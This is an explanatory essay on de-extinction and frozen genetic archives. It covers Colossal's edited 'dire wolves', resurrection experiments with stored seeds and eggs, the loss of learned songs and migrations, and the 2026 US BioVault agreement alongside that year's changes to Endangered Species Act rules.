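According to Enikos' *Τέλος στα σενάρια τύπου Jurassic Park*, the geneticist Pontus Skoglund put the number of differences in the millions and judged the pups to be, at best, one part in 100,000 dire wolf. Twenty edits out of two million differences would give that fraction. Colossal's figures suggest a smaller one. The company has said the two species share 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves 12 million differences in a genome of 2.4 billion letters. If each of the 15 extinct variants changed one letter, the edits would have removed about one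 in 800,000 of those differences.

Counting differences in DNA letters is a crude way to measure how alike two animals are, because most differences between related mammals probably have little or no effect, while one change in a gene that controls growth can make an animal noticeably larger. Colossal could argue that it chose the differences that matter, although nobody knows how many of the 12 million affect a dire wolf's body or behaviour, and the company's own scientists do not suggest that the number is small. Turner and colleagues wrote that restoring complex traits may require editing tens of thousands of letters.

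The number of edits is less certain than it first appeared. The CNA commentator claimed that only one of the 14 altered genes came directly from a dire wolf, which conflicts with the company's figure of 15 extinct variants. More recently, Newsbomb's *Δύο νέοι ανταρόλυκοι γεννήθηκαν σε ένα ιστορικό επιστημονικό πείραμα* reported that each animal has 9 to 28 edits, which Colossal selects from 20 sites in the genome. Five sites are in stretches that code for proteins, and 15 are in stretches that regulate genes. No plausible correction would change the result much, because even 28 edits are a tiny share of several million differences.

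### The defence by appearance and function

Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, defended the name in April 2025 using the morphological species concept, which classifies organisms by their form. She argued that an animal that looks and acts like a dire wolf and fills its role counts as one. A month later she told New Scientist that nobody could bring back an identical copy of a lost species, and that her company's animals were grey wolves with 20 edits. Lamm was less careful, telling Reuters "They are dire wolves" in a December 2026 interview published in Cyprus Mail's *De-extinction company announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026). He dismissed other names as a matter of words and taxonomy, not biology.

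Lamm is right that a name does not change the animals. Whether a rebuilt animal could belong to the old species is a separate question. But the defence also depends on biological claims, some of which are testable.

The best evidence that Colossal's edited wolves resemble dire wolves is their size. At two years old, Romulus weighed 134 pounds (61 kg) and Remus 132, about a third more than an average grey wolf and within the range that researchers estimate from dire wolf fossils. When they were six months old, Colossal said they might reach 150 pounds, but they have not. Large male grey wolves in Alaska and northern Canada can also weigh more than 130 pounds, so weight alone does not distinguish these animals from grey wolves. To find out how much the edits contributed to their size, the company would have to raise unedited clones of the same donor on the same diet.

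Colour is weaker evidence, because fossil bones do not show whether dire wolves were white, and some grey wolves are. National Geographic observed in April 2025 that the edits made the clones look more like the fictional dire wolves in *Game of Thrones*. Skulls and teeth would be a better test, because the La Brea tar pits in Los Angeles have yielded the remains of thousands of dire wolves. Scans of the grown animals would show whether their jaws are more like those of the fossils or those of ordinary grey wolves.

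It is almost impossible to check whether Colossal's animals behave like dire wolves, because no one ever recorded how wild dire wolves lived. The company reports that its first three animals eat, play and hunt together, but grey wolves do too. The three were also bottle-fed as newborns and never met an adult dire wolf they could have learned from.

### IUCN's term "proxy"

In 2016, an IUCN committee published guiding principles that define de-extinction as producing proxies, which are functionally equivalent to an extinct species but are not "faithful replicas". Under this definition, even a completely successful project produces a substitute. The committee chose the term "proxy" because it held that nobody can fully recover a lost lineage.

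The committee listed selective breeding, genome editing and cloning as ways to make proxies. Novak does not count clones as proxies, and would limit de-extinction to adapting a living organism so that it fills an extinct one's ecological role. His examples require no gene editing. Conservationists moved giant tortoises from Aldabra to small islands off Mauritius, where they took over the role of an extinct local tortoise. After peregrine falcons disappeared from the eastern United States in the 1960s, breeders crossed several subspecies and released the offspring, and falcons now nest across much of the region. Both replacements live in the wild, so ecologists can measure their ecological effects there.

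Turner and colleagues place de-extinction on a continuum from a functional proxy to an organism indistinguishable from the original. They describe the animals that their method would produce as proxies. Colossal's own scientists therefore describe their work more modestly in a journal than the company does in its announcements, which is why Davinack and Daniels mainly criticize the announcements.

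Eleven days after the announcement, IUCN's canid specialists refused to call the pups dire wolves or even proxies. The Wildlife Society quotes two of their reasons. They saw no evidence that the pups' actual traits differed from those of grey wolves and resembled those of dire wolves. They also argued that knowledge of the dire wolf's behaviour, appearance and ecology is limited because the species is extinct. Perhaps no project with an Ice Age animal could fully meet the standard set by the second reason. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims success, and a company cannot show that its animal matches an original whose way of life is mostly unknown.

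Colossal has replied with *Alignment of Colossal’s Dire Wolf De-Extinction Project with IUCN SSC Guiding Principles*, which goes through the principles one at a time, starting with conservation benefit and ecological role. The zoologist Philip Seddon, who chaired the working group behind the principles, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever" and that the pups were genetically modified wolves.

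A proxy for the dire wolf would need an ecological role, and it is hard to say what that would be. The large Ice Age mammals that dire wolves hunted are mostly gone, and the climate, competitors and parasites have changed. The CNA commentator argues that grey wolves could serve as top predators in the same places if people stopped shooting them. Colossal's chief animal officer, Matt James, says in National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) that the company does not intend to release its animals into the wild. It plans to study them on one or more reserves. If it keeps to this plan, nobody will be able to observe whether the animals are functionally equivalent to dire wolves.

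### The second litter

Colossal announced two more pups on 1 December 2026. Baer was delivered by caesarean section on 18 September, and Ghost was born on 30 October, a day before his planned caesarean. They are clones of each other and come from a different grey wolf than the first three animals.

Shapiro wants to know whether the same edits have an equally large effect in wolves from different families. Christopher Preston, an outside expert on wildlife and the environment, told National Geographic that this was a worthwhile question, because the effect of an edited gene depends heavily on the rest of the genome. Two donors are a very small sample, though. The edits also differ slightly between the litters, so if Baer and Ghost grow up smaller than Romulus, the cause could be the donor, the edits or their upbringing.

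The five animals cannot start a population. Both donors were male, so every clone has male chromosomes. Colossal introduced Khaleesi as a female in 2025, and she looks female, but she has no functional ovaries and cannot reproduce. Her development surprised the company. Romulus and Remus came from the same donor as Khaleesi but developed as males, so the donor's genome is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The editing, the cloning or chance could also have contributed.

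Colossal wants to build a pack of six to eight animals, then create fertile females from the cells of female grey wolves, and eventually have the animals breed naturally. Until they do, the project will not have achieved restoration in the sense of producing living, reproducing organisms, whatever their species. James considers DNA from 50 wolves ideal for a breeding population, although some captive programmes manage with 10 or 12 founders.

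More grey wolf donors would protect the pack against inbreeding, but they cannot recover the variation that dire wolves had. By the founder formula, two unrelated donors carry 75% of the variation in their population, and 50 donors carry 99%, but all of it is grey wolf variation. Dire wolf variants appear only at the few sites that Colossal edits, and the company has two fossils to copy them from.

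## What living populations do while stored copies wait

Colossal's wolves fall short of dire wolves largely because so little of the dire wolf has survived. Collectors could build a far better archive for a living species, with seeds or cells from hundreds of individuals, all in perfect condition. But the samples would match the population only as it was on the day of collection. Organisms outside the archive keep breeding, dying and learning from one another, and other species keep living in and on them.

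Since stored seeds and eggs can still grow, biologists can measure some of the difference between a stored generation and its living descendants by raising them side by side. They call this a resurrection experiment.

### Field mustard before and after a drought

If plants flower earlier than they did in old records, they may have evolved, or they may only be responding to warmer weather without any genetic change. To tell which, researchers can grow plants from old stored seeds and from recent seeds in the same place at the same time. All the plants then experience the same weather, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from their genes or from the condition of their seeds.

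Franks, Sim and Weis (2007), in *Rapid evolution of flowering time by an annual plant*, studied how field mustard evolved during a drought. Field mustard is a weed that sprouts with southern California's winter rains and dies after setting seed. By luck, they had seeds from 1997 from two sites about 3 km apart, one with sandy soil that dries quickly and one in a marsh that stays moist longer. The drought shortened the growing seasons from 2000 to 2004. Plants that flower late in a short season die before their seeds ripen, so the team expected the mustard to evolve earlier flowering. They collected seeds again in June 2004.

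The 1997 seeds had aged for seven years, and an old seed may produce a slow seedling regardless of its genes. The team therefore first grew a "refresher" generation, raising plants from both collections in a greenhouse and crossing them to get fresh seeds with two 1997 parents, two 2004 parents or one of each. All the new seeds were the same age and had ripened in the same greenhouse. More than 94% germinated in every group, and the subset they weighed showed no difference between the years.

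For the main experiment, the team grew 1,800 plants from these seeds and stopped watering them after 33, 51 or 81 days to imitate short, medium and long seasons.

| | 1997 parents | One of each | 2004 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to first flower, moist site, long season | 58.8 | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Days to first flower, sandy site, long season | 42.8 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| Plants surviving, moist site, short season | 50% | 60% | 75% |

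Over seven generations, flowering shifted earlier by more than eight days at the moist site and by almost two at the sandy site. The hybrids flowered roughly halfway between their parents, as expected if the gene variants involved add their effects together. The sandy-site plants already flowered early, and about 90% survived the short season whichever year their parents came from.

At the moist site, however, half the plants from 1997 stock died in the short season, compared with a quarter of those from 2004 stock. The seeds were healthy, and only seven years separated the two stocks. The 1997 stock came from hundreds of plants and included the variation that selection had worked on, so a population regrown from it could probably evolve in the same way, but only after heavy losses. The wild plants seem to have adapted without a crash, since *Rapid genome‐wide evolution in Brassica rapa populations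 following drought*, a later genetic study of the same populations, reports no noticeable fall in their numbers.

Franks and colleagues also checked whether natural selection could account for the change, using an equation from plant and animal breeding:

R = n × S × h²

In the equation R = nh²S, R is the change in average flowering time and n is the number of generations. S, the selection differential, is roughly the number of days by which successful parents differ from the average plant. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation among plants that comes from gene variants with additive effects. At the moist site, S was −7.67 days in the 2003 season and h² was 0.46, so the equation predicts that flowering would come 24.7 days earlier after seven generations, almost three times the real change. At the sandy site it predicts 8.2 days, about four times the real change.

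Selection was therefore more than strong enough, but the equation predicted the amount of evolution poorly. Part of the error arose because the drought covered only five of the seven years, though the equation would still predict 17.6 days for five generations at the moist site. Selection in 2003 may have been stronger than usual. Some of the 2004 plants may also have grown from seeds that had lain dormant in the soil, which would make them fewer than seven generations removed from the 1997 plants. A curator can't calculate how far a wild population has diverged from a stored sample using one season's fieldwork, so measuring the difference requires collecting a new sample and growing both.

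### Water fleas in lake mud

Water fleas are small freshwater crustaceans that produce tough resting eggs. Some never hatch, and sediment buries them while they are still viable, creating a natural archive. *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* explains how researchers take a core of mud from the lake bed, slice it into layers, date the layers from their radioactive isotopes and hatch the eggs from each layer.

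Researchers hatched eggs laid in one British lake in 1955–1965 and 1995–2005. Between those periods, the lake warmed steadily and its heat waves became more frequent and intense. According to *Thermal evolution offsets the elevated toxicity of a contaminant under warming*, animals from the later eggs could stand higher temperatures before they stopped moving and coped better with 4 °C of warming.

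Adapting to heat also seems to have offset the extra harm that zinc oxide nanoparticles, a pollutant, did to the resurrected animals in warmer water, although their lake had never been exposed to contaminants. This benefit did not appear in a later experiment, *Rapid evolution in response to warming does not affect the toxicity*, in which water fleas evolved in heated tanks, so it may depend on how the animals adapted.

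Researchers have also hatched old water flea eggs and revived a bacterium that infects the fleas, and found that parasite and host had each evolved in response to the other. An animal restored from an old archive would face parasites that had spent decades adapting to its relatives. It could be defenceless against them, or it could benefit if they had lost the ability to infect its type.

### Pearl millet in Niger

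Crops also evolve in farmers' fields. In Niger, where pearl millet supplies most of people's calories, farmers pick out good spikes after the harvest and sow their seeds the next year. The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, became much drier in the early 1970s, and lines of equal rainfall in Niger moved 100 to 150 km south.

*Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel* (Vigouroux, Mariac and colleagues, 2011) compared 192 millet samples collected in 1976 with 420 collected in 2003 from the same 79 villages. After 27 years in storage at 4 °C, 87% of the older seeds tested still germinated, compared with 90% of the newer ones. The researchers grew both sets at a field station in Niger over three seasons.

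To measure change within varieties, the team paired 136 samples from 1976 with samples of the same variety from the same village in 2003. The 2003 plants flowered 1.2 days earlier on average and were 6.6 cm shorter. When the team repeated the comparison with fresh seeds grown from both collections, the difference in flowering time was 1.4 days. Early-flowering weedy millet, which often grows among the crop, could not explain the result, because the 2003 samples contained less of it.

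The genetic evidence also points to selection. A form of the gene *PHYC* associated with early flowering rose from 9.9% to 18.3% of copies. Vigouroux and colleagues estimated the millet's effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would change by chance at the same rate) at about 12,800. In a population that large, chance would typically shift such a frequency by only about one percentage point over 27 generations. Sampling error adds about two more, because the team read the gene from one seed per sample. The 8.4-point rise is much larger than these two effects would typically produce.

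The millet's shift of a day or so is much smaller than the mustard's, but if the millet kept evolving at the same rate, it would offset most of the shortening that one climate projection gives for the Sahel's rainy season. The projected shortening is seven days by the end of this century, which Vigouroux and colleagues convert to 1.9 days per 27 years. However, the early form of *PHYC* also goes with shorter spikes, so the adaptation may reduce farmers' harvests.

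Farmers in 2003 were growing largely the same varieties as in 1976, so a genebank that compared its catalogue with the variety names used in the villages would have judged its collection up to date and detected none of this.

### What these experiments can and cannot show

A resurrection experiment shows that a population has changed genetically, but not why. To connect the mustard's evolution with drought, the researchers also needed the three watering treatments and measurements of selection in the field. The method works only for organisms with a stage that survives storage.

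Comparing samples from two dates can miss changes that happened in between. According to *Dead or alive*, a review of sediment archives, one population of water fleas evolved resistance to toxic blooms of cyanobacteria and lost it again within a few decades. An archived sample from before the blooms might have looked the same as one taken after them.

A more serious difficulty is that storage can itself select for certain flowering times, because the genes that help a seed survive may also affect when the plant flowers. Weis (2017), in *Detecting the “invisible fraction” bias in resurrection experiments*, points out that this bias is trivial when most seeds survive. Suppose half the seeds in a store would flower after 50 days and half after 60, for an average of 55. If 10% die, all of them early-flowering, the survivors' average rises to only 55.6 days. If 50% die, all of them early-flowering,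 it rises to 60, and a researcher could mistake the five-day difference for evolution.

A refresher generation doesn't remove this bias, because dead seeds leave no offspring, but it does deal with the separate effects of age on the seeds that survive. Artificially aged seeds have produced plants that flower later, which could make descendants look as if they had evolved to flower earlier. According to *Investigating a Potential Bias in Resurrection Experiments to Measure Adaptive Evolution*, a 2026 test with another strain of field mustard, researchers have so far recorded the invisible fraction only where 69% of the older seeds failed to germinate. The Niger samples had 87% germination, so the invisible fraction is unlikely to have affected them much.

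Collecting seeds too late can also distort the sample, because the plants that mature fastest have already dropped theirs. Franks and colleagues used seeds collected in May 1997 and June 2004. If the later date had any effect, it probably made the evolution of early flowering look smaller than it was.

Living populations do not always keep up with a changing climate. Franks and colleagues warn that abrupt change can push reproduction below replacement before a population can adapt. *A resurrection study reveals limited evolution of phenology* found little change in flowering time across the whole range of the scarlet monkeyflower. The study did not grow a refresher generation before comparing the plants, so storage effects might have hidden some evolution. An old sample of a species like this may still be close to the living plants.

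### The regent honeyeater's song

Unlike a mustard plant, many animals learn from their parents. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of bird species learn their songs or calls from others of their species.

The regent honeyeater, one of these species, used to move through the woodlands of south-eastern Australia in flocks of hundreds. Most of its habitat has since been cleared, and fewer than 250 wild birds may remain. Only males sing the full song. A young male cannot learn it from his father, who stays silent while raising chicks and chases them away before he sings again. The young bird has to find another adult male within about a year, after which his song hardly changes.

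Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, identified 228 wild male honeyeaters between 2015 and 2019 and classified the songs of 146. They found that 27% of the males sang something other than the normal song of their region. Eighteen, or 12%, sang none of their own species' song and copied other species instead, including wattlebirds, friarbirds and, in one case, a parrot. Seven professional ornithologists listened to a sample of the recordings without knowing where they came from and agreed with 89% of the classifications.

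The male honeyeaters that copied other species had fewer males of their own species within 1 km and within 50 km than other males did, and at least four were more than 100 km from the nearest known male. They probably didn't meet a tutor in time to learn their own species' song.

Males with unusual songs were also less likely to have a mate. In the researchers' statistical model, their odds of being paired were about a tenth of those for males with the local song, and those that did pair were less likely to nest. Once a pair had nested, the male's song made no detectable difference to whether chicks fledged. Crates and his co-authors caution that this is a correlation. Females may be hardest to find in the same sparsely populated areas where males develop unusual songs.

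Later findings suggest that the disadvantage of a changed song may be temporary. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*, studied a "clipped" version of the song, with half the usual number of syllables, in the Blue Mountains near Sydney. Between 2015 and 2019, 5% to 10% of males there sang it, and they had trouble attracting mates. Since 2020, between 50% and 75% have sung it each year, and they have paired more successfully. The earlier males may have struggled more because their song differed from their neighbours' than because it was short.

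The full version meanwhile vanished from the wild. Nobody detected it there in 2021.

### Teaching the song to zoo birds

Zoos have bred regent honeyeaters since 1995, but they founded the colony with nestlings that had not yet learned the species' song. Keepers then housed young males together, away from adults. The males apparently learned from one another and settled on an adult song that resembles juvenile babbling. The living colony therefore preserved the species' genes for 25 years but not its song. Zoo-bred females came to prefer the zoo song to the wild one, according to *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, a 2026 paper on the attempt to restore the wild song.

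The attempt to teach young honeyeaters the wild song began in the 2020–21 breeding season and tested several methods over three years. The team first played recordings of wild song to males during their first six months. "That just completely failed," the biologist Daniel Appleby says in The Telegraph India's *Singing lessons for honeyeaters*. The team then housed young birds with two wild-born males that still sang the full song, and after three months the young birds began to sing it too. Some learned it well enough to serve as tutors the following year.

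In the third year the team also cut the groups to about six young birds per tutor. Infobae's *Los mieleros regentes están en peligro de extinción, perdieron su canto* (2026) reported in September that the share of young birds that learned the wild song rose from zero to 42% over the three years. By then the zoos and their partners had released 556 birds since 2000, including some males that had learned the song. Dubbo Photo News' *Bid to restore “lost birdsong” given a boost* reports 41 new chicks at the Dubbo zoo, about half of them males that will join the lessons.

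The tutoring succeeded, but only narrowly. The two tutors joined the zoo colony in 2019, and by 2021 no wild male was singing their song. If the zoo had waited two more years, it would have had recordings of the song but no wild male to teach it.

The song's benefit after release is also uncertain. The tutored males learned the version that was normal in the Blue Mountains between 2015 and 2019, but most wild males there now sing the clipped one. If females prefer whatever is common, the tutored males may be at a disadvantage until there are enough of them. Recordings from 1986 to 2011 contain longer songs with more syllables, so the programme has rescued a recent stage of a changing tradition rather than the original song.

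Recordings may work better for other species. Crates and Appleby's 2025 review describes an experiment in which wild savannah sparrows learned songs from loudspeakers. It also describes captive zebra finches that had never heard an adult tutor, but whose descendants developed a wild-type song within four generations. So some songs can come back from a recording, or even without one, if young birds' inborn tendencies lead them towards the song. The regent honeyeater's song did not come back either way in 25 years of zoo breeding.

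Where recordings fail, the best precaution is to start a captive colony with adults. *Social learning and culture in birds* recommends older founders because they have had time to learn. Frozen embryos and cells can only produce animals that begin life having learned nothing.

### Migration in bighorn sheep

Bighorn sheep in the western United States migrate between seasonal ranges, following the "green wave", biologists' term for the new growth that spreads across the land in spring. The sheep seem to learn the routes from one another and from experience.

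According to the 2025 review *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity, demography and the conservation of migratory ungulates*, sheep and moose from migratory populations stopped migrating when people released them in unfamiliar country, although there was a green wave of new plant growth to follow. They had the same genes as before and could presumably recognise fresh grass, but they did not know the area. Over decades, the animals became better at tracking the new growth, and migration reappeared. When newcomers joined a population in which some animals already knew the area and had begun to migrate, they migrated within one or two years.

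Sheep grown from frozen embryos would be at least as badly off as the first group, since they would know no landscape and have no mothers of their own kind to copy. But migration would be easier to recover than the honeyeater's song. Some routes suit the terrain and the timing of plant growth better than others, so animals can rediscover a good one without a teacher, whereas nothing in the landscape would guide a young honeyeater to its species' song. Restored herds could probably regain some kind of migration, given several decades and land that people had not fenced or built on in the meantime. Whether the loss of the old tradition mattered would depend on whether a continuing history has value in itself.

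### The condor's louse

Most animals also carry other species, some of which live nowhere else. The California condor had its own louse, *Colpocephalum californici*. By 1982 fewer than 30 condors remained in the wild, and conservationists used them to start a captive colony. That programme has produced more than 300 wild birds and about 200 captive ones. The louse is extinct. According to *Conservation of parasites* (2023), people are believed to have killed it deliberately while setting up the colony.

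A captive colony doesn't have to lose its parasites, which disappear mostly because keepers treat the animals for them. *Captive individuals of endangered Philippine raptors maintain native feather mites* describes captive birds of prey that still carry the mite species they had in the wild. If the condors' keepers had wanted to save the louse, they might have left it on a few birds.

A frozen cell line does not preserve the lice that live among a condor's feathers. A condor restored from cells would hatch without them, and the louse would die out with the last living bird unless someone had preserved it separately. Few people would miss the louse, but a goal of preserving species, taken literally, gives it the same weight as the condor. *Conservation of parasites* describes the result of spending roughly 115 million dollars as one species saved and one lost. The Frozen Zoo's total counts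 only the animals whose cells it holds, so it would not show the loss of species that depend on those animals.

### When the older stock is better

Stored organisms do not change, which can also be an advantage, because conditions sometimes return to what they were and the old type may then be the better one. In West Africa rainfall began to increase again, and from the 2000s farmers kept or reintroduced late-flowering millet, according to *Genomic footprints of selection in early-and late-flowering pearl millet landraces*. These types need a longer season. Theory likewise predicts that the slower mustard plants of 1997 would do better in wet years, because a plant that grows longer before flowering can produce many more seeds. Water fleas hatched from the right layer of mud could still have the resistance that their descendants lost.

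A seed bank could supply such types after the living population has lost them. Growers would usually sow them alongside the plants already growing or cross them with those plants, so the archive would not need to replace the fields. Plant scientists have stocked at least one archive, Project Baseline, specifically for comparison with living plants. It holds frozen seeds from ten or more natural populations of each of 61 North American species for future resurrection experiments.

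Small living populations also steadily lose variation that freezing would preserve. If no new variation arrives, they lose an average of 1/(2N) of their remaining variation each generation, as in the founder formula, but with N now the effective population size. The total loss over 27 generations, the number between the two millet collections, depends heavily on N.

| Effective size | Variation left after 27 generations |
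|---|---|
| 12,800 (the estimate for Niger's millet) | 99.9% |
| 200 (roughly the regent honeyeater) | 93% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 25 | 58% |

Vigouroux and colleagues found no drop in the millet's overall genetic diversity, which agrees with the first row. The other rows apply to many endangered animals. California condors still have little genetic diversity, and Pacheco, Parish and colleagues (2020) say in *The endangered California Condor (Gymnogyps californianus) population* that this leaves them especially vulnerable to infectious disease. Frozen cells from 50 unrelated animals would keep nearly all the original variation for as long as the cells last, whereas a herd of 50 would lose almost a quarter of it in 27 generations.

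When a population is small, a frozen sample can be a better record of the species' genes than the living animals are, but only living animals adapt to the climate, sing or find their way to summer pasture. Breeders can return some of the stored variation to a living population, as they did with Willa's cells.

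## The US BioVault and the fear that archives weaken protection

A frozen archive can preserve variation that a small living population would lose, so it makes sense to have both. Some conservationists fear that officials who can point to an archive may put less effort into protecting the living organisms. The United States is a good place to look for this effect because its government agreed in June 2026 to help store material from every species on the national endangered list, then reduced the legal protection of those species' habitats in July.

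### The agreement of June 2026

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species the government lists as endangered or threatened. The journalist Matthew Phelan reports in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (2026) that the list has 1,662 US species and 638 foreign ones. On 25 June 2026, the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal Biosciences, the company that made the edited wolves, announced a plan to store samples from every listed species.

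The agreement is a memorandum of understanding that commits no federal money. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species* (2026) lists the agreement's aims as preserving genetic diversity, using genomic data in conservation planning and training people to do both. Brian Nesvik, director of the department's Fish and Wildlife Service, said that biobanking could "complement existing conservation tools". The department did not promise to bring back any species that dies out.

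Colossal Biosciences announced that its BioVault would freeze living cell lines, reproductive tissues and DNA, and that it would publish the genome sequences for free. The company called the result "a permanent genetic backup". Its chief executive, Ben Lamm, said the material could support "future restoration if a species is lost entirely", according to Reuters' *US to create genomic and cellular 'BioVault' for endangered species*.

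For many listed species, including birds and reptiles, nobody could currently do this. The company's list of materials also leaves out seeds, which are the best archive for most plants.

The size of the task is another problem. At the usual minimum of thirty founders per species, 2,300 species would require samples from 69,000 animals and plants. Lamm has said that Colossal will spend tens of millions of dollars. At $50 million, that is about $725 per individual for growing the cells, sequencing and storage. Colossal could easily reach its goal of covering every species with far fewer individuals, but those samples would be a poor basis for restoration. The company has set no deadline, and Gabriela Mastromonaco, the chief science officer of Toronto Zoo, told the New York Times (Zimmer and Einhorn 2026) that the plan was hugely ambitious and that the announcement lacked details that would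 be standard in many other countries.

### Who controls the samples

Federal biologists will usually collect the samples, and Colossal will analyse them and store them in Dallas, later keeping duplicates at its other sites. Reports differ on who will own the samples. Matt James, Colossal's chief animal officer, told Reuters that they would belong to whichever organisation provided them, while The Daily Upside's *Trump Admin Teams with Startup on ‘Noah’s Ark’ of Endangered Species DNA* reported that the federal government would own them. The agreement runs for five years, but either side can end it. If one does, Colossal keeps whatever it collected with its own funding, equipment or personnel, according to Zimmer and Einhorn.

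These accounts are compatible if federal biologists collect nearly everything. But Colossal is paying for the project, and it is unclear who would keep a sample that a federal biologist took with the company's equipment. Seeds stored at Svalbard, by contrast, always remain the depositor's property.

Colossal may also use the stored material for its own research, including "biotechnology development". It has promised open access to the sequences, but when the agreement was announced it had not said whether it would try to make money from the cells.

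Oliver Ryder, a geneticist at the organisation that runs the Frozen Zoo, told Zimmer and Einhorn that it seemed risky to entrust the samples to a for-profit company without a long track record. The Frozen Zoo is an older archive of the same kind, so Ryder is not neutral, but his concern is reasonable. The cells of Willa, the black-footed ferret, were stored for more than thirty years before they were used, which is six times the length of this agreement. Lamm replied that a company with enough capital was more likely to preserve samples for the long term. Colossal is worth more than $10 billion on paper, but its current revenue comes from cloning pets and horses.

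### The Dubai vault

Colossal had announced a larger archive on 3 February 2026, at the Museum of the Future in Dubai. In *Colossal Biosciences to Build World's Largest Genetic BioVault in Dubai*, an article on the company's website, Kluger (2026) writes that the archive is meant to hold samples from more than 10,000 species and to open in 2027, with a nine-figure investment from the government of the United Arab Emirates. The first samples are to come from the world's 100 most imperilled species. Colossal has named the snow leopard and the northern white rhino among them, although the list was not final.

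Colossal describes the Dubai vault as a store, a working laboratory and a resource for future de-extinction. According to Axios' *Dallas-based "de-extinction" startup to open biovault in Dubai* (2026), the company is counting on public excitement about long-extinct animals to fund science that could help living ones. Critics worry that this excitement may leave people thinking extinction is easy to reverse.

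### What the Interior Secretary said in April 2025

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum praised Colossal on X on 7 April 2025, the day it presented its wolves. He wrote that de-extinction could help create a future "where populations are never at risk". He also compared the endangered species list to the Eagles' "Hotel California", saying that species enter and never leave. He said that 97% of species added to the list were still on it, and blamed a preference for regulation over innovation.

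He was blunter at a staff meeting two days later. Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* quotes him as saying that if people were in anguish about losing a species, they now had an opportunity to bring it back. He told his staff to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal" instead of raising money to get animals listed. He also called the technology "one tool" for getting species off the list.

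The 97% figure is about right. Inside Climate News' *The Trump Administration Dismisses the Endangered Species List as ‘Hotel California’* reports that the government has listed more than 2,370 species since 1973, of which 54 have recovered and 26 have gone extinct. That leaves just under 97% still on the list. Burgum treats this as failure because so few species have recovered, while the law's defenders point out that only about 1% have gone extinct.

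David Wilcove, an ecologist at Princeton, says recoveries are slow because most species get protection only when very few individuals are left, and because federal money per species has dropped substantially as the list has grown. Burgum's complaint about regulation also has some support. The law professor Jonathan Adler argues that restrictions on private land give owners a reason to destroy habitat before a protected species arrives. In North Carolina, the closer a timber plot was to endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the pines young, before they could become nesting trees.

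Burgum has since said that recovery and delisting should be the measure of success. Public Domain reports that a draft plan for the department used the number of species delisted as a benchmark. The government also delists species it declares extinct, so a count alone would treat extinctions as successes along with recoveries.

### What the government changed

The most important change concerns the word "harm". The Act forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, and it defines "take" to include harming one. Since 1975, federal rules had counted some habitat damage as harm. Under the 1981 version, the damage had to actually kill or injure wildlife by seriously disrupting its breeding, feeding or sheltering.

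The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to delete this definition on 17 April 2025. They received about 358,000 comments and published the final rule on 14 July 2026. It took effect in September. According to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*, the Service now reads "take" as an act that is aimed at a particular animal and directly affects it. Changing habitat that is unoccupied at the time never counts. On this reading, a landowner may drain a salamander's breeding pond while the salamanders are away in the woods, even if that leaves them nowhere to breed.

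Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising listed species or destroying their critical habitat, the land the government has designated as essential to them. But more than two-thirds of listed species depend at least partly on private land, where the old definition of "harm" mattered most.

On 17 July the department also ended the option of giving threatened species the same protection as endangered ones by default, so each threatened species now needs its own rule. The Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) says that officials will weigh economic and security effects when they designate critical habitat, and may exclude an area if doing so would not cause the species' extinction.

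| Date | Statement or action | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | Burgum praises de-extinction | innovation works better than regulation |
| 17 April 2025 | Agencies propose deleting the definition of "harm" | the definition goes beyond the Act |
| 25 June 2026 | The Service and Colossal announce the BioVault | preserving genetic diversity |
| 14 July 2026 | Agencies publish the final rule on "harm" | the definition goes beyond the Act |
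| 17 July 2026 | The department changes rules on threatened species and critical habitat | lower costs, and closer agreement with the Act |

The government has also waived the Act's protections for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. In November 2026 a federal court dismissed lawsuits against the waiver because only an appeals court can hear them (Setty, 2026, *DC Court Says It Can't Hear Gulf Species Exemption Suits*).

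New listings have almost stopped. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counts three species listed in nearly two years, all under court orders, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. The Center has an interest in the comparison because it is suing the government over the lack of listings, but the gap is very wide. The slowdown also affects the archive, because the BioVault's goal covers only listed species. A species still waiting for a decision may get neither legal protection nor a place in the freezer. By one estimate, 47 species have gone extinct while under consideration.

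### What critics infer

Critics connect Burgum's enthusiasm with these changes. Mike Senatore, vice president of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, responded to his post in April 2025 by saying that genetic technology could not be the solution to extinction, least of all while the administration was trying to destroy habitats and legal protections. The group had already been campaigning against those policies. PEER, a group that supports public employees on environmental issues, wrote that Burgum had suggested the Act no longer really mattered because gene editing could reverse extinction.

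PEER's summary goes beyond what he said, since he called the technology one tool. But he did present calling Colossal as an alternative to listing a species, which is how protection under the Act begins. His remarks are good evidence that a senior official has described restoration as a substitute for protection, though they do not show that this belief led to the rule changes.

The agencies' own reasons for the rule are legal and economic, and neither depends on frozen cells. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) argues that the old definition must therefore match the best reading of the Act, and that it does not. The agencies base that reading on a dissent Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1995, before anyone had cloned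 an endangered species. The Department of the Interior (2026) added in its announcement of the rule that the definition had driven up costs for landowners and businesses.

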